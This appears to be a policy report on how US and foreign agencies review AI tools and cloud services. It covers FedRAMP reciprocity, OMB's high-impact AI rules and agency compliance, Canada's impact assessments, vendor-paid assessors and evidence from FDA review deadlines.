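The Defense Department has had a reciprocity rule for more than a decade, but its leaders have had to keep repeating it. A March 2014 instruction told the armed services to accept one another's authorizations as far as possible and to document any refusal. In May 2024 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, again ordered them to reuse existing security tests unless the risk was too great. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, a chatbot on a network the services share, even though the Air Force had approved it. The Army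 may have had good reasons, but the episode shows that one service's approval did not bind another. That September, the Pentagon listed reciprocity among the ten principles of its new approach to cyber risk.

Reciprocity between the Pentagon and civilian agencies works best for less sensitive data. The Pentagon accepts a moderate FedRAMP authorization for its lowest cloud category, which covers information cleared for the public and other low-risk material. It adds its own requirements and review for more sensitive data.

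Texas certifies cloud services for state agencies through a programme called TX-RAMP, which accepts some outside reviews. According to *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate, a vendor can go through a state assessment or take a fast track based on audits it already has. A vendor can also earn TX-RAMP's higher level by reaching "Ready" status with GovRAMP, a non-profit that checks cloud services for state and local governments. This works because both programmes draw on NIST's catalogue of security controls. The federal government was still working out its own rules for accepting outside certifications in early 2026. OMB had told FedRAMP in 2024 to set criteria, and FedRAMP opened a proposal for public comment in January 2026.

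### What carries over for an AI system

Suppose the housing department has already approved the assistant, and the disability department now wants it.

| Evidence about the assistant | Can the disability department reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Security of the vendor's servers | Yes, for data no more sensitive than FedRAMP assessed |
| The model's resistance to hidden instructions | Mostly, if it uses the same model version and gives the assistant similar access to files and tools |
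| Accounts, settings and files the assistant may open | No |
| Accuracy on claims | Only where the rules match, and after adjusting for the mix of claims |
| How much caseworkers rely on the answers | No |

An assistant's accuracy may differ between two departments even when both apply the same rule. Suppose the assistant is right on 98% of simple claims and 70% of claims with irregular earnings. In the housing department, one claim in ten has irregular earnings, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2%. If half the disability department's claims have irregular earnings, its accuracy is 84%. The housing department's average would mislead the disability department, but with separate results for each type of claim, the disability department could calculate its own average.

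Staff habits matter as much. If the assistant gives wrong advice on 50 claims in 1,000 and caseworkers catch 80% of the errors, ten wrong decisions get through. If caseworkers are short of time and catch only 20%, 40 get through. The disability department has to watch its own caseworkers to find out how many errors they catch. It can still borrow the housing department's test design, such as how it sampled claims and recorded whether caseworkers overruled the assistant.

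### China's two routes

China separates the approval of a model from the approval of products that use it. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company tests the service with at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

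A company that builds an application on an already filed model can take a lighter route and register it with the regulator's local office. In the first three months of 2025, the regulator recorded 54 new registrations and 44 new filings, bringing the totals to 159 registered applications and 346 filed services. Applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, which makes them easier to trace if the model proves faulty. American departments could similarly record the model and version behind every AI use.

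The lighter route saves companies from repeating the tests of the model's answers. Many of those tests check for political content the government bans. Neither route checks whether an application gets benefit rules right. An assistant used only by caseworkers would probably not need a filing, because the measures cover services offered to the public.

### One approval or two?

Requiring a second approval blocks more bad products but also more good ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by comparing hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several decision-makers can approve it.

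Suppose a reviewer passes 80% of good products and 30% of bad ones, and a second reviewer judges independently with the same pass rates. If a product needs both approvals, a good one passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If either approval is enough, a product fails only when both reviewers reject it. A good one then passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. The table applies these probabilities to 100 products, of which 80 are good.

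| Rule | Good products approved (of 80) | Bad products approved (of 20) | Share of approved products that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers must approve | 51.2 | 1.8 | 3% |
| One reviewer decides | 64 | 6 | 9% |
| Either reviewer can approve | 76.8 | 10.2 | 12% |

Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring both approvals rejects 12.8 more good products and 4.2 more bad ones, while accepting either approval lets the same numbers of additional products through. Ignoring the cost of the reviews, the stricter rule is better if a bad product does more than about three times as much harm as a good one does good (12.8 ÷ 4.2), and the looser rule is better if it does less. This threshold falls as the share of bad candidates rises. If half are bad, the stricter rule is better when a bad product's harm exceeds about three-quarters of a good product's benefit.

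A department could accept anyone's approval of a tool that finds pages in a manual, but require a second check of a tool that advises on who keeps a benefit.

The second check is much less useful if it repeats the first. A department that reads the same assessor's report will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, requiring both approvals lets through 19.5% of bad products instead of 9%. The disability department would therefore use its time better by testing the product on the department's own claims than by rereading the security file, because such a test can reveal faults that the first reviewer could not have seen.

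Sharing one review also concentrates the risk. Suppose ten departments consider a bad product, and any review has a 30% chance of approving it. If they review it separately, three will adopt it on average. If they all rely on one review, there is a 30% chance that all ten adopt it, and otherwise none do. The average is the same and the government does a tenth of the reviewing, but a mistake reaches every department at once. OMB suggests that several agencies jointly authorize heavily reused services, because no single agency's assessment accounts for the risk to all of them. Agencies must also tell FedRAMP if a vendor's monitoring reports worry them so much that they would probably withdraw their authorization to operate, so that one department's discovery can protect the others.

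### Shopping for an easy sponsor

If departments accept each other's approvals, vendors have a reason to look for the most lenient department. If a vendor can try three sponsors, each of which independently passes 30% of bad products, a bad product gets through 66% of the time. With five sponsors, the figure is 83%. A single lax sponsor can let through as many bad products even if vendors don't shop around.

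Vendors can shop for a lenient sponsor when they choose the sponsor, the approval counts everywhere, and other departments do not hear about refusals. Sponsors have little reason to be strict if most of the harm from a bad product would fall on other departments. Vendors chose their sponsors under FedRAMP's traditional route, but sponsors were so scarce that most vendors were probably glad to find one. The greater danger was that other agencies would read too much into one sponsor's approval, as they did when the Justice Department approved GCC High.

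A shared minimum standard limits the damage if a central office checks every product against it. Suppose a vendor can try three sponsors but must then pass a central reviewer, and that each sponsor and the central reviewer approve 80% of good products and 30% of bad ones. About 79% of good products and 20% of bad ones get through both stages. However lax the sponsors are, no more than 30% of bad products can reach the list. This protection works only if the central office can refuse products, which FedRAMP found very hard to do with GCC High once agencies relied on it.

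FedRAMP's 20x process prevents this kind of shopping by removing the sponsor. Every vendor faces the same central reviewers, although vendors still choose their own assessors. The standard has to satisfy the most cautious department, because FedRAMP's rules normally don't let that department require vendors to use an approval route it trusts more.

Departments have no shared minimum for the accuracy of AI systems. If they had to accept one another's accuracy tests today, the assistant's vendor could seek approval from the department with the simplest claims and present that 95% accuracy to all the others. A useful first standard would require departments to report accuracy for each type of claim, the number of claims they tested and the model version. The disability department could then estimate the assistant's 84% accuracy on its own claims before spending caseworkers' time on a trial.

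## Can departments and outside assessors do the reviewing?

American departments already review their own uses of AI, and private firms check the security of many of the cloud services they buy. Both arrangements spread the work over many reviewers. But a department that reviews a tool usually wants to use it, and the vendor usually pays the firm that assesses it. Since the rules for high-impact AI took full effect in April 2026, the main weakness has been that each department decides for itself whether those rules apply.

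### What OMB leaves to departments

OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. It kept the main safeguards and the waiver process, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who promotes AI use and makes sure that risky uses follow the rules. Agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a use.

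AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes this for 15 categories of use, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and decisions on who keeps a benefit. For the caseworkers' assistant, the process would go as follows:

1. The benefits department enters the assistant in its public inventory of AI uses, which it must update at least once a year.
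2. It classifies the assistant, which OMB presumes to be high-impact once it advises on who still qualifies. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, and the department must publish a summary.
3. It tests the assistant under realistic conditions, for example on closed claims.
4. It writes an impact assessment. This covers the expected benefit compared with the current process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the dates for reassessment. A colleague who did not work on the assistant adds comments, and the official who accepts the risk reads them and signs.
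5. It trains caseworkers to interpret the answers, arranges human oversight and gives claimants a way to appeal, which can be its existing appeals process.
6. It keeps monitoring the assistant for errors and for changes, such as a new model from the vendor.

If the assistant does not meet these requirements, the department must stop using it. Nobody outside the department has to agree at any step.

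There are two exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, so a six-month trial with 20 caseworkers would probably qualify. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply and did not provide for extensions.

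### What happened at the deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and not all replied. Veterans Affairs did the most, filling in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses already in operation and retiring four others or moving them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Neither of the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had information about appeals.

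The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from a total of three uses, which ended the requirements for those uses. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor updated their inventories.

A completed inventory is weak evidence of a good review because it records that a department tested a system but usually not what the test found. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February that the Homeland Security inventory contained the required information, but the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform.

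The inventories were also often incomplete. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required risk-management information. The figure comes from the 2025 inventories, which agencies began publishing in January, so it largely describes the situation before the deadline.

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the missing sections. It also relabelled a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted the tool's entries on safeguards. Without explanation, it removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers, along with the risk information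 officials had entered. It added the high-impact label to one airport screening tool.

Waivers are rare. FedScoop found that most agencies do not mention any in their inventories. The Energy Department is one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not class as high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the law firm Ogletree. It is much easier to reclassify a use as not high-impact, because an official need only write to the chief AI officer once, with no 30-day report to OMB or annual renewal. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

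Homeland Security has since made waivers easier within its own rules. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said these waivers require no independent review or notice to Congress or the public, and have no expiry date (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact uses. The waiver power matters more for the department's own prohibitions, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

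### Who counts as high-impact?

The government reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The shares differ greatly between departments, as figures in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* show.

| Department | Reported AI uses | Share classed as high-impact |
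|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | About 240 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | Under 1% (two uses) |
| NASA | 425 | Under 1% (one use) |

Agencies' different missions explain some of this. NASA says most of its systems are still in research. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain, because OMB's definition of high-impact AI expressly covers health and safety. One of the department's agencies plans to have AI do the "first cut at scoring" of scholarship essays but did not list this even as presumed high-impact. FedScoop could not establish whether the department had misclassified anything, and the department did not answer its questions.

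Most disputes concern the words "a principal basis". FedScoop reported that Homeland Security decided ELITE, a Palantir tool that produces leads for its immigration agencies, is not high-impact because it only supplies "normalized address data". The tool does output only address data, but that data can determine which homes officers visit.

OPM has given departments a general argument for the narrow reading. It holds that if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision and the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for it. OPM's chief information officer wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" about hiring tools (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly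 influence who gets a job, by assessing and recommending candidates, without triggering the safeguards.

OPM's argument depends on officials having time for an independent review. Suppose a caseworker needs 15 minutes to work out a claim properly and so can handle 30 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If the benefits department expects 60 claims a day once the assistant arrives, caseworkers will have half as long for each and will probably accept many of the assistant's answers. An auditor could check this from the system's logs. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A department in that position cannot rely on human review to keep a tool out of the high-impact category.

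Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggested to FedScoop that an easier test would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. More uses would qualify, so reviewers would have more to do. The test would suit a benefits assistant, but it might also capture a tool that only sorts mail.

Departments still use the category, however. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had carried the Biden administration's equivalent label, 175 kept a strict classification and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained a strict classification. Brookings could not track uses whose names had changed, so it may have missed further downgrades.

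### What auditors found

Inspectors general have examined how two departments classify their AI tools. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* found that clinicians used two general-purpose chatbots provided by Veterans Affairs, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for patient documentation, although the department did not class either as high-impact. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The department did class a separate AI tool for writing clinical notes as high-impact, so it had to be tested before use. Staff could therefore do similar work with a tested product or an untested one. The department also had no specific way to report safety problems caused by AI-written notes. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) adds that the department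 did not centrally evaluate the chatbots' prompts or output.

The caseworkers' assistant could drift into high-impact use in the same way. Veterans Affairs classed a larger share of its uses as high-impact than any other department did, so even a careful department can make this mistake. Officials classify a product when they introduce it, and nobody has to tell them when staff find another purpose for it.

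The Agriculture Department's inspector general found more basic failures. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports that 73 of 82 AI uses went into operation without an ATO, the signed security approval. Auditors then picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested high impact and found that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. It had also missed OMB's deadline for the safeguards. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it can't show how many of the 82 were misclassified, and a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is unsafe. The department agreed with the findings and promised a checklist for every IT purchase, which its chief AI officer or a delegate would approve or reject.

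The inspector general also doubted that the list of 82 was complete, because it relied on staff reporting their own uses. GAO reported that the tax agency's inventory was missing AI tools. It also reported that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, and that officials could not say why, citing missing records and staff turnover. An auditor who samples only from the inventory will miss any uses that departments leave off it.

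The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that delegation favours well-funded agencies and may leave uneven protection for the people AI affects most. The Agriculture Department's record is consistent with that, but money is not the whole explanation. The Pentagon has far more money, yet GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that its office overseeing responsible AI faces workforce and collaboration problems.

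### Canada's four levels

Canada also leaves reviews to departments, but asks them for a score instead of a yes or no. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. This includes an assistant that recommends an outcome, even if a caseworker makes the final decision, which avoids most of the American argument about "a principal basis".

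Before using a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire on topics such as how reversible the decision is, how vulnerable the people affected are and what data the system uses. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale.

| Level | Score | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
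| I | Up to 25% | No outside peer review |
| II | 26–50% | At least one form of expert review |
| III | 51–75% | The same, plus a human final decision and approval by the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Normally two forms of expert review, a human final decision and approval by the Treasury Board |

The reviewers can be government experts, academics, researchers at non-profit organisations or contractors, and the department must publish the review or a summary. Only level IV systems go to a central body for approval.

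Scoring makes the reasons for a classification visible, but departments still fill in the answers. The questionnaire reduces the score by 15% if the department reports enough safeguards. A system that scores 58% would drop below 50%, from level III to level II, and would no longer need a human to make the final decision. This gives departments the same incentive to overstate their safeguards as to add them.

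Departments must publish their assessments, but few have appeared. In April 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University released a register of 303 uses of AI in the Canadian government, when the official portal held about 20 assessments. The gap overstates non-compliance because many of the 303 uses did not involve decisions about individuals, and the directive originally exempted systems that departments had bought or built before April 2020. But outsiders could not tell which uses were exempt and which departments had skipped the assessment.

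### Assessors whom the vendor pays

A second way to delegate review is to use private assessors, such as the firms that vendors hire for FedRAMP. An assessor that reports too many faults can lose a customer that may bring in revenue for years. Microsoft told ProPublica that it hired Kratos to guide it through its first federal authorizations and then to carry out the annual assessments.

FedRAMP knew about the conflict of interest. It encouraged assessors to tell its staff in confidence anything negative that they were unwilling to tell their clients or put in their reports, according to ProPublica. FedRAMP learned through this channel of assessors' private doubts about GCC High, Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. People who had worked with FedRAMP said the channel brought out problems the government might otherwise have missed, but undermined the purpose of an independent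 assessment. Departments relying on the official report did not hear those doubts. Kratos, one of the assessors, stands by its assessment, which recommended the product.

Pollution audits offer better evidence than a single case of how often assessors soften their findings. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less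 likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and their plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. It is also easier to repeat a smoke measurement than an AI test, whose result depends on the prompts, the model version and the sample of cases. But FedRAMP could copy the payment rule. Vendors would pay a standard fee into a pool, and the government would assign the next qualified firm. Vendors could no longer choose a firm that already knew their system, which would probably slow some assessments. One proposal would use federally funded research centers for frontier models, which would also avoid having vendors pay their assessors directly.

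Departments can hire assessors too. The Agriculture Department is considering a contract with an outside firm to test and validate AI products. A firm hired this way doesn't depend on the vendor, but its client wants to use the tool.

### What delegation gains and loses

The best argument for delegation is that departments have the information needed for a review. In a benefits department, for example, caseworkers know the rules, see the AI assistant's mistakes and hear from claimants who lose money. The department also bears the blame when a decision goes wrong. Many departments can conduct reviews at the same time, although pooling equally skilled reviewers would shorten queues.

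The blame is a weaker incentive than it appears. Officials get credit for faster decisions soon after launch, while errors surface slowly through individual appeals, which some claimants never file. The chief AI officer, who is supposed to promote AI as well as police it, feels the same pressure. Moving the classification decision to a central office would not automatically remove that pressure, since OPM is a central office and it advised departments to apply the label less often.

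It is hard to measure how much delegation reduces safety, because the inventories record missing paperwork, not harm to the public. The evidence does indicate that departments with resources can complete the required reviews, as Veterans Affairs did for 90 uses, but that they cannot reliably identify on their own which uses need review.

### Central standards and sampled audits

These findings favour dividing reviews between departments and a central office. The central office would write the tests and definitions, audit a sample of departments' decisions and review only the uses with the most serious consequences. Departments would review the rest. The benefits department could approve an assistant that advises caseworkers, but would need central approval for one that stops payments without a caseworker's decision.

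A central office that evaluated the most serious tenth of the 445 high-impact uses each year would need only 12 specialists, at the 12 person-weeks per evaluation assumed earlier. Evaluating all 445 would take 121. One more specialist could spend a day on each of the 110 uses that departments had presumed high-impact and then reclassified, which would take about half the year. OMB can already demand the written reasons for those decisions, so this check would need no new law. But OMB's memorandum gives chief AI officers the power to reverse the decisions, and a central office would need that power too.

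Random audits can estimate how often departments misclassify uses. About 3,050 uses were never presumed high-impact. If departments had misclassified 5% of them, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten errors, which would put the overall rate between roughly 2% and 8%. The audit would miss more than 140 other misclassified uses.

Whether audits deter misclassification depends on the chance of an audit and the penalty for getting caught. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, a department saves about $68,000 by avoiding a 12-week evaluation. If auditors sampled 200 uses, each use would have a 6.5% chance of an audit, so a department that considered only money would classify honestly if getting caught cost it more than about $1 million. If auditors concentrated on policing, health care and benefits and checked half the uses there, a penalty of $136,000 would be enough. Suspending a popular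 tool for a few months might cost that much. OMB's rules already call for ending uses that do not comply, but they leave each department to impose the penalty on itself.

No government appears to have tested the whole design on AI, so there is evidence only on its parts. OIRA shows that a small office can choose a minority of cases to review and overrule agencies that call a rule insignificant. The two inspectors general found missing approvals and clinical uses that had not been classified, neither of which the inventories revealed. Their findings support auditing how staff use a tool as well as how a department describes it. But the Agriculture Department's audit examined a 2024 inventory and appeared in May 2026, too late to catch a tool before staff relied on it. The Gujarat experiment supports repeating some of the tests. Canada has adopted the tiers, but its few published assessments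 offer little evidence on how well the top tier works.

A mixed design would have the same problem as the GCC High review if departments could put a top-tier system into wide use before sending it to the central office. They could run a small pilot while they waited, but the central office would have to see the application before the pilot began, because a department that has already reclassified its system has no reason to apply.

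## Do more reviewers, fees and deadlines shorten the wait without weakening the review?

Extra reviewers shorten the wait, and there is little sign that they make reviews worse. Deadlines also speed up decisions but may let more faults through. The best evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it in the United States. Its records show how long each review took and whether the drug later proved dangerous. FedRAMP cleared its backlog in 2025 with far fewer staff, but its published results measure speed and don't count missed faults.

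### Fees in return for deadlines

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve good drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress, drug companies and patients' groups. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would spend the money on more staff and decide most applications by a fixed date. According to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, the listed fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996.

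The FDA had faced no such deadlines in the two decades before the Act. Afterwards it had six months to review a "priority" drug, one that offered a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months to review any other. Congress and the agency cut the 12 months to ten after 1997. The FDA promised to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten. If it failed, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. OIRA faces no penalty when it misses its 90-day limit.

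Average FDA drug review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average could stay above the deadline set by Congress because the FDA can meet that deadline by rejecting a drug, which sends the work back to the company. The total wait can also exceed FedRAMP's 30-day target, which excludes time spent waiting for the vendor.

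The bargain also shaped how the FDA spent its money. The National Academies found that the drug centre's growth went largely into shortening reviews. The first two versions of the law barred the agency from spending fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale, and the third allowed only a narrow exception. An AI office with the same restriction could approve the benefits department's assistant quickly but have no money to check it after the vendor replaced the model.

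### What a hundred more staff achieved

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tested how the size of the FDA's staff and the characteristics of drug companies affected approval times for 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of staff funding mattered much more than its source.

The study is more convincing because about 15 of the years it covers came before the fees. But staff numbers and deadlines both changed in the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The estimate also can't hold for unlimited hiring. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 people in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At 3.3 months per hundred extra staff, that would have shortened reviews by almost 45 months, more than the average review took in 1991, so each new recruit must have helped less as the queue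 shrank.

The result agrees with Bolton and colleagues' study of OIRA, which found that reviews took longer when the office was short of staff. Neither study measured whether extra staff changed the quality of decisions.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of about 300 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1993. They found that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had to leave the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 3% of the others.

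The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings but replied that the agency's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. The gap of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about eight, so reclassifying a few more drugs could change the conclusion.

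Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analyzed timing and safety separately. For timing, they used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the monthly chance that a drug still under review would be approved. After the deadlines began, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped nearly twelvefold from that peak. Before the deadlines, approvals did not bunch in the sixth month.

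The bunching of approvals also moved when the deadline did. For standard drugs, it appeared in the twelfth month under the first rules and in the tenth month after 1997, although the fall after the tenth month was not statistically significant. It is hard to explain this shift by anything except the deadline.

Carpenter and colleagues also studied the safety of drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the year of submission, the company's experience, whether the drug had priority and how many similar drugs already existed. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

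Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the data in *Time Enough for Safety* and argued that the 2011 study contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting the data and accounting for those differences, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in the answer, as Carpenter had in defending his own finding.

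Drugs that raise difficult questions take longer to review and may also be more likely to cause harm, even if nobody hurries, which could explain the link. Carpenter and colleagues tested this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved after a similar time under the old rules, and reported that the link remained. But drugs and medical practice had changed between the two periods. The evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make its decisions less safe.

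Even if the safety effect is real, deadlines might be worth having. If the corrected figures are right, an increase of ten percentage points among 88 drugs means about nine more drugs with a serious problem over 13 years, but patients got most new drugs sooner. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* noted that there was little evidence on whether the FDA was too fast or too slow, partly because the harms and benefits of speed are hard to measure.

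Carpenter and colleagues found signs in data on the FDA's advisory committees that hurried reviewers skimp on the final stage, when they settle the drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. The equivalent for the benefits assistant would be the conditions attached to its approval, such as which claims caseworkers may use it for. A reviewer with two days left might approve a sound product with badly written limits on its use.

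An AI office could reduce this risk by letting reviewers extend a deadline once if they publish the reason. Its auditors could also check a larger share of the decisions made in the last few days before a deadline. The FDA relaxed its adherence to review deadlines in 2008.

### More decisions with fewer people

FedRAMP cleared its backlog without fees to pay for extra staff. Its public roadmap (2025) reported that staff numbers fell from a peak of 80 in January 2025 to 20 in July. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that FedRAMP had 28 staff in September, after losing about 50 people that year, and that its budget had been cut from $22 million to $11 million. FedRAMP also cancelled nearly all spending that did not go directly on staff.

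| Fiscal year | FedRAMP's budget | Authorizations | Budget per authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $24 million | 49 | About $490,000 |
| 2025 | About $11 million | 144 | About $76,000 |

The last column overstates the gain in efficiency. The budget also pays for writing rules and running the marketplace, some of the work on the 2025 authorizations had been done earlier, and FedRAMP postponed much of its other work to clear the backlog. Some of the staff who left may never have reviewed a case. Even so, the office made its fastest progress while it was losing most of its staff, so the speedup must have come from moving the remaining staff to final reviews and narrowing what those reviews examined.

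The effect of the narrower review on security is still unknown. In GSA's August announcement (2025), FedRAMP director Pete Waterman said that 20x had shown "that security and speed can coexist", but the published figures support only the claim about speed.

It may take years to find out whether the review has weakened. If 5% of the roughly 350 services authorized before 2025 later had a serious security failure, and 10% of the 144 authorized in 2025 did, the failure rate would have doubled. But that would be only about seven extra failures, barely distinguishable from chance. The FDA debate drew on about 300 drugs over 13 years, and researchers still disagreed about a tripling.

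FedRAMP has started to publish some of the records needed to check whether services that passed a shorter review need correction more often. In July 2026, it added a history of events to each product's marketplace page and began showing which certified products were under a corrective plan (FedRAMP, 2026). It also regularly tests the inboxes through which vendors receive urgent security messages. The comparison would be valid as long as FedRAMP looked equally hard for problems in services that had shorter and longer reviews.

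### Finding and keeping reviewers

In September 2025 FedRAMP called its "ability to hire and retain the qualified staff" its biggest risk. It planned to grow from 28 people to 43 in fiscal year 2026, adding eight federal employees and seven contractors, on a budget of about $10 million. Because of a federal hiring freeze, it might not be able to fill the positions even with the money. All its contractors worked under one contract, and FedRAMP expected to have to rebid its main support contract at the end of the year, after which it might not keep the same staff.

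Hiring is slow even for a willing candidate. A recruit must pass a background check, typically covering five years, and FedRAMP tells applicants that it will not know how far the check has progressed or how long it will take. FedRAMP launched its own recruitment scheme, the FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service, in March 2026. The government-wide Tech Force had hired only ten people by June.

In July, Waterman wrote on LinkedIn that federal hiring was "terribly broken" and criticised how veterans' preference could block other candidates. GSA put him on leave on 31 July, three days before FedRAMP opened 20x to all vendors, and reinstated him in late August (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*). The dispute over hiring left the office without its director for the first weeks of a major launch.

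Will reported that by November FedRAMP was talking about certifying thousands of products. At the rate of its record year, certifying 2,000 would take almost 14 years.

Fees would tie the number of reviewers to demand. FedRAMP's money comes from a fund that depends on Congress, so a surge of applications does not increase its budget. If each of the 144 vendors authorized in 2025 had paid $100,000, the FDA's listed fee for 1993, FedRAMP would have collected $14.4 million, more than its budget. At $250,000 a person, the fees would pay for 57 specialists.

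A fee might also discourage careless applications. Waterman told MeriTalk that the first 20x pilot drew more submissions than his staff could handle, and that too many of them "were not good enough", so FedRAMP restricted who could enter the second pilot. But a fee would fall hardest on small companies. The cheapest authorization that vendors described to GAO cost about $300,000, and a $100,000 fee would add a third. The government could charge small vendors less, or refund part of the fee when a package arrives complete.

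A fee paid to the government creates less of a conflict of interest than a payment to a private assessor, since the vendor can't take its money to a more lenient reviewer. But an office that needs fees to pay salaries has a reason to please applicants, so it should collect the same fee whether it approves or refuses a product, and Congress should let it spend the money on monitoring.

### What one more reviewer saves

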